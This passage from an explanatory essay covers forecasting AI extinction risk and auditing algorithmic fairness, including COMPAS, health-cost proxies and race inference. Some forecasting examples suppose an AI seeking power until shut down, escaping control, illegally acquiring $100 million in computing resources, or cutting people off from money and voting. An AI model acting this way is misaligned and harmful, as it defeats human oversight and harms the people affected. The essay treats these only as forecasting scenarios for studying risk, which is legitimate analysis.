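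The second test came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated American deaths from Covid-19, first as things stood and then under 13 hypothetical policies. Nobody could observe most of these outcomes, so each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median. Although the teams had no contact, their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. The teams' combined forecasts suggested that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would have prevented more than 40,000 deaths that year.

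Later research matched parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of contact tracing, but gave weaker support to the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy. Some of their forecasts could also be checked against what happened. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters paid for accuracy might have missed by as much, but the teams' agreement evidently didn't guarantee that their numbers were right.

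*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts the Covid-19 results but questions whether they apply to AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no better way to predict each other's estimates. They doubt that effort helps with AI extinction because they think there is too little evidence to uncover. The assumption about prediction became doubtful once the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament published its medians. A forecaster who has to match a panel of superforecasters can now start from 0.38% and adjust slightly. If others do the same, their estimates will converge even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

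Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that forecasters may share a bias, which reciprocal scoring can't detect. In the mathematical model behind the method, each forecaster observes the truth plus a random error, and the errors average to zero. If everyone shares the same additional error, both teams' medians move by that amount and the scores don't change. Two teams that both say 3% get perfect scores whether the true risk is 3% or 0.03%. Karger and colleagues address the worry about bias by recruiting people with strong track records, which works only if accuracy on other subjects carries over to this one.

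In their anonymous survey after the Covid-19 tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but put the typical difference between their reports and their beliefs at only 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes extending the method to other things that nobody can score directly, including how insightful an explanation is and how much a policy would reduce a risk. The method is easier to trust when the outcomes are eventually known. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests using such scores to find good forecasters without waiting for the hundred or so resolved questions that it says are otherwise needed. Once enough questions resolve, the results will show whether the early scores picked the right people.

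### Warning signs

People who disagree about the probability of extinction may still agree that certain earlier events would be alarming. To find such events, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, asking each for a probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 and for events that would change it. They turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions and chose a small set for closer study. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if that event happened. On average, the experts put the probability of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

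The survey software applied the same coherence limit that catches Hickman's sceptic, and asked people to revise answers that broke it.

A good warning sign must be likely enough to matter and able to change someone's mind. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two in a measure called the value of information, the average amount by which learning whether the warning sign occurred would reduce a person's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems cutting many people off from their money, voting, travel or the internet by 2030. If that happened, the extinction estimate would rise to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% for the forecasts to be consistent. The entropy is 0.0079 now and would average 0.0059 afterwards,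 so learning the answer would reduce this person's uncertainty about extinction by about 25% on average.

The table gives each group's average estimate of an event's probability, followed by the average factor by which the event would multiply their estimated probability of extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet | 16%, ×13 | 37%, ×1.9 |
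| By 2030, a panel finds that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and feasible | 39%, ×1.9 | 25%, ×0.8 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 38%, ×2.4 | 54%, ×1.4 |
| By 2070, no AI system is both very capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 34%, ×0.8 | 46%, ×1.5 |

These averages come from very few people. The factor of 13 comes almost entirely from the superforecaster whose estimate would rise a hundredfold, while the other seven superforecasters' estimates would hardly change on average. Only four to six experts answered each question, and they were not a representative sample of AI researchers.

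Still, the answers suggest that evidence before 2030 won't resolve much of the experts' uncertainty. The average question for 2030 would resolve only 0.63% of it, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070. The superforecasters showed no clear difference between the two sets of questions. But they rated the new questions for 2030 as nine times more informative, on average, than popular AI questions on forecasting websites, so looking for good indicators is worthwhile. It also takes a lot of time, with more than 20 long interviews for the first stage alone.

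Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk for all 16 combinations of four leading indicators. Their average for extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the earlier survey, mostly because two people had raised their estimates. Those two may have been responding to the news or to thinking through the scenarios. If all four indicators came true, the group's estimate would rise by a factor of 10.7 to about 10%, which is still below the experts' average before any of them had come true.

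In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical, to discuss AI and look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

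The two sides were closer about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them how likely severe harm was over the next thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon severe harm would happen and whether it would amount to extinction.

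### When evidence moves nobody

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests why people with different views of AI don't converge. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, but the essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't, and that more data may not help.

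Under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts belief between two views only if one of them predicted it better. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a "dangerous" view, on which advanced AI usually escapes control, and 90% to a "safe" view, on which institutions keep control. Both views gave an 80% chance to something that has just happened, such as a company releasing a much stronger model. The new probability of the dangerous view is

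(0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.8) = 0.10,

exactly what it was before. The ratio of the two predictions, called the likelihood ratio, is 1. A thousand such events would change nothing. If the dangerous view had given 80% and the safe view only 40%, the ratio would be 2, and each event would double the odds on the dangerous view.

| Belief in the dangerous view at the start | After ten events with a ratio of 1 | After ten independent events with a ratio of 2 |
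|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% |

According to the essay, the AI debate resembles the middle column. People who expect doom and people who expect safety can both account for everything that has happened so far, so their estimates mainly reflect the view they started with. The same event may also move their estimates in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown software flaws, one person might raise their estimate because they conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, while another might lower theirs because they expect the scare to lead to regulation before anything worse happens.

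McCaslin and colleagues found hints of this in their survey. If there were no capable, aligned AI by 2070, the experts would become more worried and the superforecasters less, perhaps because the superforecasters would infer that nobody had built very capable AI at all. The finding about pathogens would also move the groups in opposite directions.

A commenter on the essay replied that everyday evidence can distinguish the views, because predictions of disaster rest on beliefs about algorithms, companies, governments and economies that people can test now. The commenter imagined a planet that had never suffered a meteor strike, and argued that if its inhabitants saw a moon-sized object approaching, they could work out the danger from physics. The essay's author answered that astronomers would agree about how meteors behave, whereas people dispute the mechanism itself in the case of AI. If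 the rival theories fit today's algorithms and politics equally well, learning more about those subjects won't show which theory is right.

The calculation is sound, but whether real views predict the same events is an empirical question. The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would never override people's starting beliefs is too strong. If the chance of extinction were 1% every year, the probability of surviving a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000, so survival would be powerful evidence against that view. The argument does hold for views on which the danger begins only when AI reaches some level of ability, because everyone expects the years before then to be safe. Many worried people hold a view like that, and the concerned experts' low scores for the 2030 questions are consistent with it. But those scores are above zero, and the same experts expect to learn considerably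 more from later events.

The essay also objects to definitions such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite record can establish that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100.

Much like the search for warning signs, the essay proposes that people with opposing views agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a disaster, and on which way it should move their estimates. It suggests, for example, an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. With such an agreement, people could change their minds in response to evidence, but the resulting probability could still be wrong, because everyone may have misjudged what the event means.

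### Money paid in advance

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they are right, but the bet can pay them in advance. A sceptic gives a worried person $1 today, and the worried person repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity still exists. With a 10% chance of extinction by then and no interest, a fair repayment is $1/0.9, or about $1.11. Someone who believed the chance was 1% but offered these terms to seem more alarmed would expect to lose about ten cents on each dollar received.

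In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance that AI ends the world by then is 50%. With a real interest rate of 2% over 13 years, he breaks even at about 35%.

But refusing such a bet doesn't prove that a person is insincere. A 10% chance of doom over ten years justifies paying only about 1.06 percentage points more interest a year than usual. A worried person who can borrow from a bank at the ordinary rate already has a better deal. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay years later. And if AI makes everyone rich, a repaid dollar will be worth much less to the lender, so the interest rate also depends on how likely people think that outcome is.

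Interest rates cover far more people. A standard formula in economics puts the real interest rate at roughly ρ + γg + h, where ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and h is the annual chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no chance of extinction, the rate is 3%. Adding a 1% annual chance of extinction raises it to 4%, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. Growth of 10% with no chance of extinction would raise it to 11%, because people who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save.

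Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this reasoning to argue from low long-term real rates that financial markets did not expect either kind of transformative AI within 30 years. The argument works only if investors have thought about the question and can act on their views. An investor who expects a catastrophe can borrow and spend, but can make a trading profit only if other investors come to agree early enough for the profit to be spent. If few investors act on such expectations, prices will mostly reflect the views of those who haven't considered the question.

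Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors expected slower growth, thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and enormous wealth. Either prospect raises yields, so the fall doesn't show which one investors thought less likely.

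## What an audit treats as the truth

The decisions and outcomes behind a disparity have already happened, so a fairness auditor doesn't have to wait for an outcome or find a substitute for one. To measure the disparity, the auditor still has to choose which cases to include, what counts as the outcome, where high risk begins, how to divide people into groups and which gap to report. Anyone with the data can find some of the mistakes in this work, but other choices rest on facts that nobody recorded.

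### Five choices, two verdicts

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the newsroom turned records from Broward County into error rates in 2016:

- *Sample.* The sheriff's office supplied scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 whom officials had assessed before trial, and used 7,214 of them to calculate error rates.
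- *Outcome label.* This is the recorded fact that an auditor treats as the truth. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.
- *Threshold.* It treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as flags.
- *Grouping.* It used the race in the sheriff's own records, so it didn't have to infer anyone's race.
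- *Metric.* It compared false positive rates and false negative rates. A false negative here is a defendant with a low score who then had a new arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

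ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, its developer, defended COMPAS with figures like those in the third row, which show that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how often flags are right. ProPublica replied that things look very different to defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classified as future criminals.

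More data would not have settled this dispute, because both sides had calculated their figures correctly from the same records. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Several papers cited in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) later proved that when the rates differ like this, a tool can't have both equally reliable predictions and equal error rates. COMPAS flagged 2,174 Black defendants and only 854 white defendants. For Black defendants, 37% of the flags were wrong, which made 805 false positives among the 1,795 with no new arrest. The share was slightly larger for white defendants, but because COMPAS flagged fewer of them, there were only 349 false positives among the 1,488 with no new arrest.

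The threshold also affected the result. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the ratio between the rates grew from about two to about three. Someone could therefore make the disparity at the higher threshold look smaller by reporting the difference, or larger by reporting the ratio.

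Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how far such choices can move a result. They trained systems on census data to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance, using 61,440 combinations of design choices. They then evaluated every system in 28 ways without changing any of its predictions. The evaluations differed in three respects:

- whether they compared white people with everyone else, or each racial group with every other;
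- whether they left out certain groups;
- which people they covered, such as the whole test population, residents of Los Angeles or US citizens only.

The score could range from 0 to 1 and was the larger of two gaps between groups, one in false positive rates and the other in rates of correct positive predictions. The best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.5% of the systems, and they were 0 and 1 for 5.8%. Simson and colleagues use "multiverse analysis" for this kind of exercise, which shows all 28 results side by side, and "fairness hacking" for picking the evaluation that makes a system look fair.

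Honest auditors would probably disagree by much less. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out. Some of the racial groups are tiny; the two smallest make up 0.33% of the data. In a group with only a few relevant members, a single prediction can change the error rate a lot, and a score based on the largest gap between any two groups will reflect that change. But a reader who sees only one of the 28 scores can't tell whether the auditor chose it for a good reason.

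### Mistakes that an outsider can find

ProPublica also made a mistake in building its sample. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by counting defendants according to the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica's arrest records stopped at the beginning of April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of records. ProPublica dropped the people in this group who had no new arrest but kept the 998 who had one.

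| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 61% | 52% |

The correction left the false positive rate unchanged, because that rate uses only people with no new arrest, and the mistake hadn't added any. The false negative rate could have changed, because it uses people with a new arrest, and the correction removed nearly a third of them. It barely changed because COMPAS happened to have flagged similar shares of the extra people (62%) and the others (63%). The racial gaps in both error rates also remained after the correction.

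The mistake affected the figures that Northpointe preferred more. After the correction, the share of flagged defendants with a new arrest fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so the gap grew from about four points to about six. Northpointe had used ProPublica's files for its rebuttal and also missed the mistake.

By then, many researchers had used the same files, perhaps more than had used any other data in the field. Recalculating the rate of new arrests from the two-year file would have reproduced the wrong answer of 45.1%. Barenstein could see the problem because ProPublica had also published the larger file it drew the sample from. No outsider could check the data Northpointe used to develop COMPAS this way, because the company keeps them private.

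An error in the labels can make an audit show a disparity that doesn't exist. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, tested speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on recordings of 112 Indian students who spoke English as a second language. The usual measure is the word error rate. This is the number of words a system substitutes, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. The human transcript is therefore the outcome label.

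Mishra and Gorana hired freelance transcribers with backgrounds like those of people who do such work for AI companies. Measured against their transcripts, all three systems appeared to work much worse for rural students than for urban ones. The researchers then compared the transcripts with the recordings and found that the transcribers, who lived in cities, had been correcting the students' grammar despite instructions not to. If a student says "he go to market" and the transcriber writes "he goes to the market", a system that writes down exactly what the student said is scored as getting one of the transcript's five words wrong and leaving out another, an error rate of 40%.

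Rural students made more grammatical mistakes, so these corrections inflated the error rate mainly for them. Cleaning the transcripts took time and money but required no new assumptions. After two rounds, the urban–rural gap disappeared, and the average error rate for all three systems was close to the industry benchmark of 10%. The study was small, and it doesn't show that speech recognition works equally well for every group of speakers. But it does show how an auditor can expose a bad label when the recording still exists.

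### Cost and illness

Sometimes the label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. American health systems use software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used program that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy, or stand-in, for the need for care, which nobody had recorded directly. By some measures of accuracy, cost looked like a good proxy.

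But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health instead of their costs, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, which also reports that patients above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for the extra help.

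The researchers simulated a fairer list to estimate the effect on enrolment. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. These swaps raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. According to Chicago Booth, this reduced bias by 86%, while PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives 84%.

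An auditor who treated cost as the truth could have collected millions more bills without finding this disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had medical records and could test whether cost tracks need. Medical records are also incomplete, because doctors can't record an illness in someone who never sees them. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illnesses, the real disparity is larger than the measured one.

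### Arrests and offences

Northpointe's user guide describes the COMPAS score as a prediction of a new offence, but both ProPublica and Northpointe tested it against arrests. Police miss many offences, and they may miss more of those committed by one group than by another. Fogliato and colleagues consider the evidence for this strongest for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that policing isn't a major cause of the racial difference in arrests.

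Fogliato and colleagues therefore carried out a sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing a result under different assumptions to see how far it moves. They varied the number of "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being caught. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that nobody was falsely arrested and that only white defendants had hidden recidivists among them. (Relaxing these assumptions complicates the formulas but doesn't change the general result.)

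Suppose that 12% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, which is enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. ProPublica's data include 2,454 white defendants, so about 294 of the 1,488 with no new arrest would in fact have reoffended, leaving 1,194 who had not. The effect on the error rates depends on how COMPAS had rated the 294, which nobody knows. If it had flagged all of them, 294 of ProPublica's 349 false positives were really correct, and the true false positive rate is 55/1,194, or 5%. If it had flagged none of them, the rate is 349/1,194, or 29%. Applying the same reasoning to the other measures gives these ranges:

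| | Black defendants | White defendants, by arrests | White, if COMPAS flagged all 294 | White, if it flagged none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% | 60% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% | 94% | 59% |

At both extremes, Black defendants still have the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate, as ProPublica found. One of these gaps can shrink only if the other grows. If COMPAS flagged between about 23% and 52% of the hidden recidivists, both gaps are larger than ProPublica reported. The groups reoffend equally often in this scenario, yet their error rates still differ. This is evidence against the popular view that the unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal reoffending.

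Northpointe's defence is more fragile. If COMPAS had flagged all the hidden recidivists, 94% of its flags for white defendants and 63% of its flags for Black defendants would have been right.

Other researchers had defended COMPAS as calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues found that the score might not be calibrated for offences, as opposed to arrests, if as few as 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists. At 7%, it could fail the calibration test whichever white defendants they were. In a second version of the test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough for it to fail if all of them had a score of 8, where the difference between the races was already largest. When the team ruled out such extreme concentrations, 30 were needed.

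Hidden offences can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. White offenders had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score, so the score appeared to overestimate the risk for white people. But if police had failed to catch 6.9% of the white people who reoffended, that could explain the whole difference. Lowering the score for white offenders might then introduce a bias.

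Arrest records from another fifty counties wouldn't narrow any of these ranges, because they would leave out the same offences. The gap in arrests is recorded, but the gap in offences is model-dependent, meaning that it rests on assumptions the available data don't test. Other evidence could help, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest surveys in which people report their own offences, along with research on wrongful arrests and convictions. Critics who say that anyone can check a disparity against data are therefore right about arrests but not about offences, on which public safety depends.

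### Several weaknesses at once

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extended this kind of analysis from faulty outcome labels to two other weaknesses of fairness data. The data may leave out part of the population, or the organisation that makes the predictions may also influence the outcomes. For example, if a lender charges one group higher interest, more of that group will default, and a system that predicts those defaults will look accurate.

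Fawkes and colleagues looked for these weaknesses in 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. Every dataset had at least one of the three, and about 60% had all three.

Their software lets an auditor state assumptions, including a limit on the share of wrong labels or missing people. It then searches for the smallest and largest disparities consistent with those assumptions and the data. Reporting such a range instead of a single value is called partial identification. The range can be very wide. Fawkes and colleagues tried the method on a system trained to have equal error rates, using a standard dataset about Americans' incomes. When they allowed for up to 5% of the labels being wrong and 5% of the population being missing, the upper end of the range reached the worst possible score. The apparent equality therefore couldn't rule out extreme unfairness. This doesn't mean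 that the system was probably unfair, because the upper end assumes that the wrong labels and missing people fell where they would increase the disparity most.

The difference in the share of each group that a system selects was the most robust measure, because calculating it doesn't require an outcome label. Measures of how often a system's predictions come true were the most fragile. Auditors therefore face a trade-off, because the disparity that is easiest to verify doesn't show whether the system made mistakes.

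An auditor can narrow the range by assuming more. One such assumption is that police are equally likely to catch every reoffender of the same race, whatever their age or criminal record. The arrested reoffenders would then be a fair sample of all reoffenders of that race, and the range for COMPAS's false negative rate would shrink to a single number. But police may well watch people with long records more closely. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can create a false sense of security. They advise auditors to run the analysis with few assumptions first, so they can see which added assumptions produce the result.

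### Outcomes that a decision hides

In the earlier example of 200 borrowers, the lender took the unusual step of lending to everyone, including the 46 people in group A and the 26 in group B whom its system had flagged, so it could measure the 15-point gap in false positive rates.

Most lenders would have refused the flagged applicants, and so would have known only that 42 unflagged people in group A and 68 in group B had repaid. If all 46 refused applicants in group A would have defaulted, the group's false positive rate is zero. If all of them would have repaid, it is 46/88, or 52%. In group B, the rate could be anything from zero to 26/94, or 28%. The true gap is 15 points, but the lender's records would also be consistent with a gap as large as 52 points to group A's disadvantage or 28 points to group B's. Records of ten thousand more unflagged borrowers would not rule out these extremes,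 because they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe it in courts and hospitals. A court learns whether a defendant would commit an offence while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them, and a hospital may learn some outcomes only for patients it treats. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but accuracy measured only on observed cases may be misleading.

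Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only 44.9% led to a loan, so whether the other applicants would have defaulted was unknown. The researchers used patterns in the data to generate artificial lending decisions and defaults for every applicant, so they had a complete set of outcomes to test against. When they evaluated prediction systems only on the applicants who received loans, they underestimated the disparities between people from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. How far this applies to real loans depends on how closely the artificial defaults resemble real ones.

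The usual way to fill in missing outcomes is to assume that two applicants with the same recorded information are equally likely to default, even if only one of them got a loan. The assumption fails if a loan officer turned someone down because of a worrying conversation that isn't in the file. Nobody can detect this from the file, but a lender could test the assumption by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accepting some extra defaults. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

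ProPublica's data have this problem too, because they contain no information on defendants who stayed in jail. Coston and colleagues used the data in their own audit and could not correct for the omission. Barenstein's correction removed people who should not have been in the sample, but it could not add the missing defendants.

An audit can sometimes reach a firm conclusion even when outcomes are missing. Liu and colleagues consider systems that make yes-or-no decisions, and measure fairness by the difference between the shares of the two groups that a system selects. Their method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current system one of the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness. If none would, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could then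 reject the current system without learning which refused applicants would have repaid.

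## When the audit has to infer who belongs to which group

ProPublica could compare Black and white defendants because the sheriff's records gave each person's race. Many organisations have no such records. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that American lenders may collect applicants' race for mortgages but not for credit cards or car loans, and that health plans lack it for most of their members. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't collect it either. To measure a racial disparity in these organisations' decisions, an auditor first has to estimate each person's race.

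### Surname and neighbourhood

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which uses census data to turn a surname and an address into a probability for each race:

P(race given surname and area) = P(race given surname) × P(area given race) / S,

where S is the sum of the same product over all races, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans but only 1 in every 100,000 other Americans. A resident with that surname then has a (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 73% probability of being Black.

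The formula assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race, so that knowing someone's surname gives no clue to where they live. This assumption often fails because relatives who share a surname tend to live near each other. Surname and area then partly repeat the same information, but the formula counts them as separate evidence.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the method to support its case against the car lender Ally Bank, which led to a $98 million settlement. Republican staff on a House of Representatives committee called the bureau's work "junk science". Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since drafted or issued rules that allow for inferring race to test insurers for discrimination, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026).

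### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose a tax agency audits 1.5% of Black taxpayers and 0.5% of everyone else, a gap of 1 percentage point. A researcher sorts taxpayers by inferred race. Of the people in the inferred Black group, 80% are Black, and of the people in the other group, 95% are not. If the labelling errors are unrelated to who gets audited, the researcher will measure these rates:

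- Inferred Black group: 0.80 × 1.5% + 0.20 × 0.5% = 1.30%
- Everyone else: 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 1.5% = 0.55%

The measured gap is 0.75 points, a quarter smaller than the true gap. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by p + q − 1, where p and q are the shares of the two inferred groups that are correctly assigned. Here that factor is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. A researcher who knew p and q could divide the measured gap by this factor to recover the true one.

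That correction can go badly wrong if the errors are related to the outcome. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Both inferred groups are 70% correct, so the shrinkage formula would give a gap of only 16 points. It fails because the people the auditor mislabels are those whose outcomes are unusual for their group.

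Auditors often set a cutoff, such as 80%, and leave out anyone whose estimated probability of belonging to a group doesn't reach it for any group. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their race. They inferred race from the neighbourhood alone, because the public data omit names. With cutoffs of 50%, 80% and 90%, the method overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a higher cutoff tended to make the error larger. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The Black applicants who remained lived in heavily Black areas, where lenders approved a smaller share of Black applicants than elsewhere.

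A low cutoff is also risky. Chen and colleagues found that it gave a smaller error because two biases partly cancelled out, which might not happen with other data. An auditor who doesn't know people's true races can't tell which cutoff is best.

They propose a weighted estimate that uses no cutoff. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. In the two-neighbourhood example, this gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours from different groups identically. In the mortgage data, most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and the weighted estimate understated the gaps.

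### Insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues show that inferred race can make one gap larger and another smaller in the same data. They took 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter register includes self-reported race, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. They then inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. It labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

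The table gives each group's average monthly premium above that of white voters, in dollars.

| | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

For the "mixing alone" column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race, then regrouped the voters by inferred race. This removed any connection between labelling errors and premiums within a race, and every gap shrank, as in the tax example. With the original premiums, using inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters and understated the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters. After adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

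The likely reason is that the method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area, and premiums also vary by area. A Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code with low premiums may end up in the inferred white group, which lowers that group's average. The study probably strengthens this effect because it uses average premiums for each ZIP code, so neighbours of the same age and gender always have the same premium. The study is good evidence that the error can go either way, but weaker evidence about how large it would be with the prices insurers charge individuals.

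### Tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, carried out a fairness audit of the IRS's tax audits. They had data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 tax audits that followed, but neither they nor the IRS knew any taxpayer's race. So they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods of 600 to 3,000 people. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

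That range comes from the weighted estimate and a second estimate made with the same probabilities. For the second, Elzayn and colleagues fitted a straight line showing how the tax audit rate rises with the probability of being Black, then read off its values at 0% and 100%.

| | Black taxpayers | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 points |
| Straight-line estimate | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 points |

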